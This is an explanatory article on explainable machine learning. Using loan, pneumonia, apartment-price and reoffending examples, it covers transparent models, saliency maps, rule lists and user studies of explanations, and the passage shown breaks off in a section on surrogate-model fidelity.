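# Transparent models, examples, saliency maps and rules as explanations of machine learning decisions

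## Four forms of explanation and how they are tested

Machine learning fits a computer model to past cases so that the model can make predictions about new ones, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a shadow on an X-ray is a tumour. The fitted model is often a calculation with thousands or millions of numbers, which nobody can follow from input to output. Explainable AI is the branch of research that tries to explain why such a model produced a particular output, or how it behaves in general.

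People want explanations of machine learning decisions for different reasons. Developers want to find faults. A loan officer or a radiologist has to decide when to follow the system and when to overrule it. A person whose application fails wants to know why, and usually what to do about it. Regulators want to check that decisions are lawful. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) cites the European Union's data protection law, which entitles people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An explanation that serves one of these groups may be useless to another. For example, an engineer may want to know whether a model would work as well with 5 inputs as with 60, but the answer wouldn't tell applicants why they were rejected.

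### One loan refusal, explained four ways

A hypothetical loan applicant earns £28,000 a year, owes £12,000 and has missed two payments. Her lender computes a score by taking her income in thousands of pounds, then subtracting her debt in thousands of pounds and five points for each missed payment. It lends to anyone who scores 10 or more. Her score is 28 − 12 − 10 = 6, so she gets no loan.

If the lender gives her that formula, she has a **transparent model**, one whose whole calculation a person can follow, so the model is its own explanation. She can check the arithmetic, dispute an input, and work out that she would have got the loan with £4,000 less debt. She can also see what the formula leaves out, such as her job and postcode.

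Many models are far too large for this, so a separate method has to compute an explanation after training. Researchers call the result a **post hoc explanation**. The remaining forms are usually post hoc, but applying them to the small formula shows what each one omits, because the right answer is already visible there.

An **example-based explanation** shows her related cases. Suppose the lender picks three past applicants. Two had missed two payments each and were refused loans. One of them earned £27,000 and owed £11,000, and the other earned £30,000 and owed £14,000. The third earned £29,000, owed £12,000, had missed only one payment, and got a loan. She may guess from the successful applicant that her second missed payment was decisive. But that applicant also earned £1,000 more than she does, and three cases aren't enough to show which difference mattered. She also doesn't learn why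 the computer counted these people as similar to her.

**Feature importance** gives each input a number for how much it contributed. When the input is an image, the features are pixels, and a heat map of their importance is called a **saliency map**. Contributions are measured against a point of comparison, such as an average applicant who earns £35,000, owes £8,000 and loses 2 points for missed payments, for a score of 25. Our applicant scores 19 points lower. Missed payments account for 8 of those points, income for 7 and debt for 4, or 42, 37 and 21 per cent. This ranking is compact and, here, correct. But debt, which ranks last, may be the easiest input for her to change, and the percentages don't show that reducing it by £4,000 would be enough. The order also depends on the comparison. If the average applicant earned £40,000 instead, income would rank first.

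Finally, the lender could give her a **symbolic rule**, an if-then statement about the inputs: if an applicant has missed two or more payments, earns under £30,000 and owes over £10,000, refuse. This is true of the formula without exception, since anyone who meets all three conditions scores below 10. It is also easy to misread. If she pays her debt down to £10,000 she steps outside the rule, and she still scores only 8. The rule covers the people who meet its conditions and leaves everyone else's case open. (A lender could also use a short list of rules as the model itself, and then the rules would be a transparent model.)

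A **counterfactual explanation**, which is closely related to these, states a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. In the usual definition, given by Bhatt and colleagues, the counterfactual for a model *f* and an input *x* is the input *c* that minimises the distance *d*(*x*, *c*) subject to *f*(*c*) ≠ *f*(*x*). Our applicant would have received a different decision with £4,000 less debt, £4,000 more income or one fewer missed payment. Which of these changes is smallest depends on how many pounds a missed payment is considered to be worth, which the definition doesn't specify. In any case, she can't undo a missed payment. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that a counterfactual can describe a model perfectly and still be no use to anyone, for instance if it requires a change in the applicant's age or race.

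### Local and global, faithful and plausible

A **local explanation** covers one decision, while a **global explanation** covers the model's behaviour as a whole. The applicant's percentages are local. The formula is global because it applies to every applicant, though she can also use it to work out her own case. An average of the percentages over all applicants would also be global, but it might not describe any individual applicant accurately.

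**Faithfulness** is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes, whether or not it looks sensible. Suppose the lender's letter had given her short time in her current job as the reason. That sounds like something lenders would care about, but the formula contains no such input, so the letter would be plausible but unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Bhatt and colleagues interviewed a company that detects drivers' facial expressions from video, and its engineers noticed that a model for spotting raised cheeks was relying on the mouth. Raised cheeks and smiles often occur together, and the model had learned to detect the wrong one. The explanation looked wrong because the model was wrong, and it was useful to the engineers because it exposed that error.

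Researchers cannot check an explanation of an unreadable model against a formula, so they have to test its faithfulness indirectly. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a common method, in which researchers delete or alter the inputs in order of their supposed importance and see whether the prediction gets worse. The result can depend on how they alter the inputs. Moshkovitz and colleagues add that different tests measure different things, so the same explanation method can pass one and fail another. Language models also write out reasons for their answers, but this text may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

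### Testing an explanation on people

A faithful explanation can still leave its reader none the wiser, so somebody has to try it on readers. Machine learning researchers seldom do. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 56 per cent of the papers claimed to evaluate faithfulness; 11 per cent included a study with users. (The classifier agreed with the researchers' own reading in 88 per cent of 25 spot checks, so these figures are approximate.)

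The most direct measure of understanding is a **simulation test**. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person finds a change to the input that would alter the output. A loan officer who understands the lender's formula should be able to predict whether the next applicant will be approved and, if not, how much debt the applicant would have to pay off to qualify.

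Baer and colleagues ran a forward simulation test with 200 people and a simulated AI. Participants saw a wiggly curve and predicted whether the AI would put it in class A or class B. The class depended on a peak or a valley in one short stretch of the curve, and random wiggles of similar size disguised it. A heat map marked the stretch but didn't show whether to look for a peak or a valley. Each person practiced on 20 curves with feedback and then had 20 without. The researchers controlled faithfulness exactly by varying how much of the highlighted area fell on the right stretch, which nobody can do with a real model.

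With fully correct heat maps, people predicted 69 per cent of the AI's decisions, compared with 50 per cent expected from guessing. At 85 per cent overlap they predicted 62.5 per cent, a difference too uncertain to interpret, and at 70 and 55 per cent overlap they were close to guessing. The 69 per cent average combines very different individual results. Of the 51 people who saw the fully correct maps, 23 predicted at least 80 per cent of the decisions, while many of the others hardly beat chance. Only 12 of those 23 could name the pattern the AI used. Every group saw heat maps, so the experiment measures the harm done by bad ones, not the benefit of having them.

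People rarely need to predict a model's output in their work. A doctor or a loan officer has a decision to make, so the natural test of an explanation is whether it helps them decide better. The proper comparison is with **AI-only support**, in which people see the AI's prediction without an explanation. A comparison with people who work unaided would attribute the effect of the prediction to the explanation. Studies should also count the cases where the AI is right separately from those where it is wrong. If an AI is right three times in four, a person who copies it every time scores 75 per cent without exercising any judgement. **Over-reliance**, which means following the AI's advice when it is wrong, can be observed only in the remaining quarter of cases.

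The easiest measure is to ask people whether they trust the system, find it helpful or feel they understand it. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 59 per cent of the people with fully correct heat maps agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37 per cent of those with the worst heat maps. Nobody with the worst heat maps had correctly predicted more than 75 per cent of the decisions.

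*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compares these measures. Participants recruited online looked at photographs of 24 plates of food, and the question was whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI, wrong on a quarter of the plates, explained its decisions either by showing four plates it had classed as similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decisions, which is a forward simulation test. The researchers call this a proxy task because it stands in for the work the AI is meant to support. In the other experiment, 102 people judged the plates themselves, most of them with the AI's recommendation to help.

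| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting the AI: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Judging the food: trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Judging the food: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Judging the food: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who had to predict the AI's decisions trusted it more when it showed similar plates, while people who had to judge the food trusted it more when it listed ingredients. A designer who had run only the proxy task of predicting the AI would have picked the explanation that users of the real system liked less. But choosing the one those users trusted more would have been worse, because the ingredient list left them more exposed to the AI's mistakes. Pictures of similar plates could reveal a mistake. If the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for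 sweet potato fries, for example, seeing four plates of fries would be a strong hint that it was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues think this is because predicting an AI's decision from its explanation takes the effort of studying the explanation, whereas people judging food can just glance at it. A small follow-up was consistent with this: of 11 people who did the food task while thinking aloud, 8 preferred the explanations that showed similar plates, as in the proxy task, perhaps because talking made them pay attention to them.

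Explanations helped somewhat in the food task. People who saw them were right 74 per cent of the time, against 68 per cent with AI-only support and 46 per cent with no AI. The AI-only group had only 19 people, although Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. Even with explanations, people scored no higher than the 75 per cent they would have got by copying the AI on every plate.

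### What organisations use

The interviews by Bhatt and colleagues are the best-known account of explanations in working systems. They took place before the end of 2020, so they describe an earlier generation of models. The researchers spoke to roughly thirty people at about twenty organisations, many of them members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that studies good practice. Feature importance was by far the most common method, usually as Shapley values, a game theory technique for dividing a prediction among its inputs. The main readers of the explanations were the engineers who had built the models and wanted to check them. None of the interviewees reported deploying a global explanation.

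One firm that worked with lenders had risk analysts review feature importance scores before launch to confirm that the model used the inputs a human would use. It hoped to show borrowers the same scores one day. An insurer planned to go further and show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium. The computation was too slow, and when the insurer let it finish, the most influential customers were outliers who affected everyone's premium. The video company could inspect a heat map for one clip but found no sensible way to combine heat maps across 100 million frames.

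Several organisations also treated expert opinion as the standard for a good explanation, and had an expert review explanations before users saw them. This is a reasonable precaution, but it checks plausibility, so an unfaithful explanation that matches the expert's view will pass.

Later surveys suggest that habits have changed little. For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (2024), Habiba, Habib and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. Data scientists used Shapley values or LIME, which also scores the inputs to a single prediction, for technical and legal readers. They had no standard method for end users, and ten of the 14 practitioners said communicating with non-technical people was difficult. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) surveyed 118 financial firms. Of those using AI, 81 per cent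 used some explanation method, and feature importance was again the most common. In interviews for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), practitioners who work with text could not agree on what an explanation was.

Moshkovitz and colleagues provide the most recent figures, from a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of these methods. Of the respondents, 71 per cent had used feature importance, in 16 versions. Some 53 per cent said they had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and 29 per cent because it was backed by rigorous research. Three quarters said the explanations had helped them at least moderately, but people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to answer the survey. Only 12 per cent had run a study with users, and 44 per cent said they did not know how to check whether an explanation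 was good.

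## A pneumonia risk model that can be read in full

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Home treatment is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer. The most accurate models were neural networks, which are far too large to read. But the researchers judged them too dangerous to try on patients, as Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

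On one dataset, the neural networks were more accurate than logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the inputs. The researchers measured accuracy by **AUC**, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77.

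The warning came from a less accurate method the project was also testing, which learned if-then rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they did better than average. But a model that used this pattern to decide who needs a hospital bed would count asthma as a reason to send patients home, where their risk would be much higher.

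The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected for asthma, for instance by deleting that input or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried about similar patterns they hadn't found. If hospitals also treat pregnant women with pneumonia more aggressively, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk, and nobody would see it. The researchers used logistic regression instead. It had the same fault, but they could see the negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number.

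### A risk score built from curves

Twenty years later Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets with a **generalized additive model**. Like logistic regression, it adds up a contribution from each input, but each contribution can follow a curve of any shape:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ)

Here *p* is the patient's probability of death, and the left-hand side is its log-odds, a scale on which 0 means a 50 per cent risk and negative numbers mean a lower risk. The log-odds start at the intercept β₀. Each feature *x*ⱼ, such as age or temperature, has its own curve *f*ⱼ, and the curve's height at the patient's value is the amount added to the log-odds. In logistic regression every curve is a straight line. A straight line can't represent, for example, the danger of both low and high body temperatures.

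The last sum contains a few terms for pairs of features whose effects depend on each other. Among pneumonia patients without cancer, the predicted risk rose with age, while among those with cancer it was highest for the youngest. The model needs a pair term to capture this difference, because a single age curve has to be the same for everybody. People can still inspect the pair term as a small heat map with age on one axis and cancer on the other.

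A technique called boosting fits the curves. It begins with every curve flat, so that all patients get the average risk. It then takes one feature, say age, and grows a very small decision tree that splits patients by age alone to best reduce the current errors. It adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the age curve. It repeats this for the next feature, using the errors that remain, and cycles through all the features many times. Each tree uses only one feature, so the trees for age always add up to a single age curve. *InterpretML* (2019) introduces a program of this type, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), and explains that very small steps stop the order of the features from affecting the result.

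After fitting the single curves, the procedure adds the pairs of variables that best account for the remaining error. Caruana and colleagues repeated the fitting on 100 random resamplings of the patients, then averaged the results to get each final curve and used the variation between them to set its error bars. They also tried splines, which are smooth curves, but these lost detail and were about as accurate as logistic regression. Trees can represent sudden jumps in risk that smoother models miss, which is one reason *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* also uses them for patient data.

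The pneumonia data covered 14,199 patients and 46 features, and 1,542 of the patients died. The finished model had 56 terms, one for each feature and 10 for pairs of features. On 4,352 patients held out for testing, its AUC was 0.858, higher than boosted trees (0.849), random forests (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843). The comparison did not include neural networks, which had beaten logistic regression on these data by about 0.02 in the 1990s and so may have scored slightly higher than this model.

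### One patient's risk, and how to change it

In this invented example, the patient is an elderly man with asthma and a high level of urea in his blood, which can be a sign of kidney damage. His other terms are all zero to keep the sum short.

| Term | Contribution to log-odds |
|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.0 |
| Age | +0.8 |
| Blood urea | +0.5 |
| Asthma | −0.3 |
| **Total** | **−1.0** |

Converting the total back to a probability gives 1 / (1 + *e*^1.0) = 0.27, so his predicted risk of dying is 27 per cent. If his doctors distrust the asthma term, they can delete it, which changes the total to −0.7 and the risk to 33 per cent but leaves every other line in the table the same. The average prediction across all patients stays about right, because the method shifts every curve so that it averages zero over the training patients.

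But 33 per cent is probably still too low if he goes home. With the term deleted, asthma has no effect on the prediction, although asthmatic patients who stay out of hospital are in more danger than others. Experts can redraw the term so that asthma adds to the risk. If they set it at +0.3, the prediction is 40 per cent. They have to choose that number themselves, because the records contain few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care.

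When Caruana and colleagues read through the real model, they found the asthma pattern again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps for the same reason, and researchers on the 1990s project had not noticed either pattern. The heart rate graph had a strange shape because of how the data had been recorded. For 91 per cent of patients the recorded heart rate was 0, which meant normal or not measured, and nobody had a value between 40 and 120.

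A model can become too big to inspect this way. In the same paper, the researchers predicted which patients would return to a large hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms. The AUC was 0.7833, practically the same as for boosted trees (0.7835). Instead of printing every graph, they showed the six terms that added most to the risk for each of three patients. One patient had a 93 per cent predicted chance of returning, largely because of 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. This is feature importance again, with the advantage that the contributions are exact, because the model adds them up to make its prediction. But six terms out of more than 4,000 are a small part of the model.

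### What the curves leave out

The asthma graph showed how much the model lowered the predicted risk, but not why. People with medical knowledge worked out that the cause was **confounding**, in which a third factor, here intensive care, produces an association that could be mistaken for an effect of asthma itself. They looked for an explanation because the result was absurd. A confounded pattern that matched what doctors expected would probably have gone unquestioned.

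Even experts cannot always explain the shape of a curve. The age curve jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that changes in activity and health insurance at retirement might explain the first jump, and that doctors treating patients over 85 differently might explain the second. But they could not rule out that the second jump came from how the model was fitted.

Correlated features cause a different problem. Blood urea and creatinine, another blood measurement in the pneumonia data, both tend to rise when the kidneys fail. One model could add 0.5 for high urea and nothing for high creatinine, while another could add 0.25 for each. The two models would give the same prediction for everyone with both levels high or both normal, and if few patients had only one high level, it would be hard to tell from the data which model was better. But a doctor reading the first model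 would conclude that creatinine doesn't matter.

This also affects repairs. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing features and retraining the model can change the remaining curves. If the hospital deletes the asthma column from its data and retrains, the curves for wheezing and chronic lung disease may show some of the false protective effect, because both conditions are more common in people with asthma. Deleting the asthma term from the finished model avoids this.

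Many different models can fit the same data about equally well. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) calls this collection the **Rashomon set**, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. If *L*(*f*) is the error of a model *f* and *L*\* is the lowest error anyone has achieved, the set contains every model with *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*\* + ε, where ε is a small tolerance. A slight change to the data or the fitting method may produce another member of the set with different curves. Rudin sees an advantage in this, because experts can choose the version that makes most sense to them. The graphs show exactly what this model computes, but the shapes of their curves are weak evidence about pneumonia itself, because another model with the same AUC might have different ones.

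Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the pair terms in current additive models are often too jagged for anyone to check against what they know. His alternative allows only simple hills and valleys, 15 of them in his main tests. The simpler graphs reduced accuracy on a dataset of bicycle hire, where the typical error was 66.0, compared with 49.4 for an EBM with unrestricted pair terms. On some of his other datasets the difference was negligible.

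### Rudin's argument and the dispute about accuracy

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that hospitals, courts and lenders should use readable models instead of explaining unreadable ones. She points out that a post hoc explanation can't always agree with the model, because if it did, it could replace the model. If it agrees nine times in ten, a person affected by a decision can't tell whether theirs is the tenth case. A readable model doesn't have this problem. It also helps people combine the prediction with facts the model lacks. For example, a doctor can see that the pneumonia model has no input for whether anyone at home can look after the patient, and so knows to take that into account.

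Her statement that "explanations must be wrong" is too strong, because the if-then rule about the loan applicant was incomplete but not false. But incomplete explanations are also a serious problem when someone's health or liberty depends on the decision, so this correction weakens her argument only slightly.

Rudin suggests forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder proposal would require organisations to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Additive models and short lists of rules would count as readable. Rudin admits that readable models take more expertise and computing to build, and that companies can make more money from secret ones. She had never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a black box, though she accepts one might exist.

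The effect of her ban therefore depends on how often a readable model is as accurate as a black box. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and readability a myth, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. She argues that if the Rashomon set, the set of accurate models for a dataset, contains a great many different models, some of them are probably simple. She also cites her work predicting electrical failures in New York, where the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, while understanding the results and correcting the data brought much larger improvements.

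Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues support her in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (2024, published in a journal in 2026). They compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability.

A larger comparison is less favourable to the EBM. *TabArena* (2025) is a public benchmark that ranks methods by Elo, the rating system used in chess. In June 2025 the best version of the EBM was rated 1,292, and LightGBM, a popular program for boosted trees, was rated 1,532. That gap implies that LightGBM wins on about four datasets in five. The competition has since got stronger, and many of the newer methods are tabular foundation models, large networks already trained on many other tables. In November 2026 *TabAbax* (2026) listed 99 methods and variants on the benchmark's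 38 classification datasets, and the best EBM had an average rank of 65. *Seldon TFM family* (2026) reports that LimiX-2 and Kumo-Tabular were the overall leaders.

Ranks don't show how much methods differ in accuracy, but *TabArena* also compares each method's error with that of the best method on each dataset. On average, the best method's error was 14 per cent lower than the EBM's and 8 per cent lower than LightGBM's. If a readable model had an AUC of 0.850, a 14 per cent reduction in error would raise it to about 0.871. That could matter a good deal in a hospital with thousands of patients, but much less where the data are full of mistakes.

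The average also hides large differences between problems. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) concludes that additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends on combinations of many features, but remain competitive on tables, especially small ones. Koike's results show this range. For bicycle hire, an EBM with only single curves had an error of 99.8, and adding pair terms halved it. For predicting diabetes from 21 health indicators, ordinary logistic regression had an AUC of 0.825 and an EBM with pair terms 0.831. *A Comparative Analysis of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found EBMs consistently strong at predicting quantities, while methods for yes-or-no questions differed less. It included no black boxes, so it helps someone choose a readable model but can't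 settle the dispute with Rudin's critics.

So Rudin is right about many datasets and wrong about others, and her proposed ban would have to apply case by case. It would also have to define "equally accurate", because otherwise a company could defend a black box for hospital readmissions on the grounds that its AUC is 0.0002 higher than a transparent model's.

The asthma case shows another weakness in the objection from accuracy. Hospitals had treated the patients in the test set the same way as those in the training set, so a model that sent asthmatic patients home would have scored better for it. Correcting the asthma term might well have lowered the AUC while making the model safer. In a talk, Caruana (2017) described an imaginary medical model with data on a million patients and an AUC of 0.95, and said it still wouldn't be safe to use until an expert had understood and edited it.

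### Apartment prices with a clear model

The researchers who found the asthma rule had time to study the model before anyone used it. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked whether a readable model also helps people who use it to make decisions. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants recruited online, and presented the work at a human-computer interaction conference in 2021.

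Participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the model's formula, and for others the model was a black box. The two-feature formula was $350,000 per bathroom plus $1,000 per square foot, minus $260,000. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the researchers chose ordinary apartments for which both models gave the same rounded prediction. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the model was presented.

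The first experiment had 1,250 participants, divided among the four versions of the model and a group with no model. After ten practice apartments, they went through twelve more. For each one they guessed what the model would predict, which is a forward simulation test, then saw the prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were deliberately odd cases that the model priced badly. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000 but which the two-feature formula valued at $1,190,000. The other, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet, so the same formula valued it at $1,516,000.

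People who saw the two-feature formula were clearly better at predicting the model's output. But on the ten ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did. They should have followed it more, because in every group the model's estimates were more accurate on average than people's own. They also reported a quarter of a point more confidence in the model on a five-point scale, but this difference didn't affect their estimates or recur in the second experiment.

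For the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people given a black box. The researchers had expected the groups to differ but had not predicted which would do better. For the two-bathroom apartment, the groups departed from the model's price by similar amounts.

| Experiment | People | Main change | Did people who saw the formula correct large errors less? |
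|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | None | Yes, with three bathrooms |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high | Yes, with three bathrooms |
| 3 | 1,000 | Own estimate before seeing the model | No difference |
| 4 | 800 | Warning about odd apartments for half the people | Yes without the warning; no clear difference with it |

The third experiment is the main challenge to the finding. Participants estimated all twelve prices before they learned anything about the model, and could then revise them. Those who had seen the formula corrected the model's errors as well as anyone else. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that participants in the earlier experiments could see their guess of the model's prediction while they chose a price, and those who knew the formula had guessed a high number. The second is that the formula may have distracted them from the odd layout,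 whereas people who have already priced an apartment themselves have looked at it closely.

The fourth experiment removed the guessing step. The effect still appeared when there was no warning, so the guess can't be the whole explanation. A red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms largely eliminated the difference between the groups, which supports the distraction explanation. An unplanned analysis of the first two experiments also supports it, because people who saw the eight-feature formula did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating ordinary prices.

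The experiments used three odd apartments, two of them invented, and a single kind of model. The participants were lay people, who often misunderstand a model's structure even when they can see it. A doctor who uses the same risk score every day might do better. Still, the results count against the assumption that anyone who can read a model will notice when it is wrong. The participants had the formula on their screens but were occupied with pricing apartments, whereas the researchers had read it to find cases where it would fail. It added $350,000 per bathroom, so extra bathrooms would obviously produce absurd prices.

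## Short rules for predicting reoffending

American courts use risk scores to help decide who gets bail or parole. One of the best known is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the formula secret. Journalists have published a sample questionnaire with more than 130 questions, such as how often the defendant has moved in the past year, whether it is easy to get drugs in the neighbourhood, and whether a parent ever went to prison. The defendant gets a score from 1 to 10, where 5 to 7 means medium risk and 8 or more means high risk.

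In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica released the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, along with their later criminal records. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used 6,907 of these records to find out whether a transparent model could predict as well. Rudin, who argues for such models in general, was one of the researchers. Their algorithm, CORELS, learns a **rule list**, which is a series of if-then statements that a person reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. This is the list it learned:

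1. If the defendant is 18–20 and male, predict reoffending.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21–22 and has two or three prior convictions, predict reoffending.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior convictions, predict reoffending.
4. Otherwise, predict no reoffending.

Reoffending here means a new criminal charge within two years. The paper's opening example gives the second age band as 21–23, but the researchers divided young people into bands of 18–20, 21–22 and 23–25.

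The researchers fitted a list to nine tenths of the records and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times with a different tenth held out each time. On average, the lists were right about 66.5 per cent of the people tested. COMPAS was right about 66.0 per cent, if a score of 5 or more counts as a prediction of reoffending. Results varied by about two points from one test set to the next, so the half-point difference is meaningless. Eight other methods, including random forests, did about as well. None of these methods is very accurate. Since 46 per cent of the people reoffended, predicting that nobody would reoffend is right 54 per cent of the time.

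The comparison slightly favours CORELS because it learned from Broward County's own records, and models of reoffending often do worse outside the place their data came from. Reducing COMPAS's ten-point score to yes or no also discards information. Still, COMPAS, which uses a secret formula and 130 questions, had no measurable advantage on these data over a rule that uses three facts about the defendant.

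### How CORELS searches

CORELS builds its lists from about 122 candidate conditions, such as "18–20 and male". It looks for the list *d* with the lowest value of

*R*(*d*) = ℓ(*d*) + λ*K*

where ℓ is the share of training cases that the list gets wrong, *K* is the number of rules before the final "otherwise", and λ is a penalty for each rule. Here λ was 0.005, so an extra rule was worth adding only if it reduced the errors by more than half a per cent of the 6,217 training cases, which means at least 32 people.

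With 122 conditions, there are about 1.8 million possible lists of three rules and 211 million of four. Older methods such as CART, which builds decision trees, avoid searching every possibility by adding whichever condition looks best at each step. This is fast, but nobody can tell afterwards whether a better model exists.

CORELS uses a method called branch and bound, starting with an empty list and adding one rule at a time. The first rule that applies to a person determines their prediction, so later rules can't correct the mistakes of earlier ones. Any longer list with the same beginning must therefore score at least as high as the mistakes so far plus the penalty so far.

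Suppose the best list found so far has three rules and an error of 33 per cent, so its score is 0.33 + 0.015 = 0.345. Another list begins with two rules that already misclassify 34 per cent of all the people. Its score can't fall below 0.34 + 0.01 = 0.35, so CORELS discards it and every other list that begins with those two rules, including nearly 1.7 million lists of five rules.

CORELS also skips rules that apply to fewer than half a per cent of people, because they can't prevent enough errors to justify their penalty. When several lists begin with the same conditions in different orders, it keeps only the best order. The search ends when it has examined or ruled out every list, which proves that the best list found has the lowest possible score. Angelino and colleagues report that CORELS usually found the best list within seconds and finished the proof within about ten minutes. A smaller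 penalty allows longer lists but makes the search much slower. On records of police stops in New York, the search took 0.6 seconds with a penalty of 0.04 and about 27 minutes with a penalty of 0.0025.

The proof covers only the training records, the candidate conditions and the chosen penalty. It doesn't show that the list is fair, or that it will predict accurately for future defendants.

### Two defendants

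Consider two invented defendants, a man of 20 with no prior convictions and a woman of 24 with three. The first rule applies to the man, so the list predicts that he will reoffend. None of the first three rules applies to the woman, so the list predicts that she won't.

Anyone can check these predictions in seconds, and they look odd, because the man has no record and the woman has three convictions. If he turns 21 next week, his prediction changes to no reoffending, although a birthday hardly changes what he is likely to do. One more conviction would change hers. The list gives no probabilities, so it doesn't distinguish these borderline cases from clear ones. It also gives no positive reason for the woman's result, since she falls under "otherwise", as would a 60-year-old who has never been in trouble.

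CORELS produced the list above, or a close variant, from seven of the ten training sets. From the other three, it produced a list with an extra rule for people aged 23–25 with two or three priors. With only age and prior convictions as inputs, it produced a shorter list that predicted reoffending for anyone with more than three priors, and for anyone under 25 with two or three. This list was again about as accurate as COMPAS.

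| List | Man, 20, no priors | Woman, 24, three priors |
|---|---|---|
| Three rules | Reoffends | Does not |
| Four rules | Reoffends | Reoffends |
| Age and priors only | Does not | Reoffends |

This is a small example of a Rashomon set. The woman could fully understand whichever list her court adopted without learning that another list, about as accurate, would have given her the opposite prediction.

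### The dispute over race

ProPublica argued that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as risky more often than white defendants, and among those who did, it had more often rated white defendants as low risk. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

Both can be true at once. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend, and 30 of 100 in another. A model flags 60 people in the first group, 40 of whom reoffend, and 30 in the second, 20 of whom reoffend. A flagged person in either group has a two-in-three chance of reoffending. But the model wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in the first group who do not reoffend (40 per cent), and 10 of the 70 in the second (14 per cent).

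The CORELS lists had the same racial pattern as COMPAS, even though they don't mention race. When the researchers made race available as an input, none of the best lists used it. The lists suggest that the pattern comes from age and past crimes. Black defendants in these records were younger on average and had more past crimes, 4.4 compared with 2.6, so a model that relies on those two factors will flag more of them.

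Angelino and colleagues conclude that the data don't necessarily show racial bias in COMPAS, as long as a court may take age and criminal history into account. That condition is disputable because police may be quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, which would bias both the count of priors and the new charges that the model predicts. Reading the rule list can't settle this, but it does show which inputs to argue about.

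With COMPAS, outsiders can't tell how much each answer counts. The researchers object to its questions about poverty and parents' behaviour, which the defendant didn't choose. They also worry about mistakes in the answers, since in serious criminal trials officials have miscalculated even a public score with nine factors.

### Rules that describe another model

In CORELS the rules make the prediction. People also use rules as post hoc explanations of models that they can't read.

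One way is to fit a short rule list or a small decision tree to the opaque model's predictions, instead of to what really happened. The result is called a **surrogate**. Its **fidelity** is the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the model:

fidelity(*c*) = (1/|*X*|) Σ 1[*c*(*x*) = *b*(*x*)]

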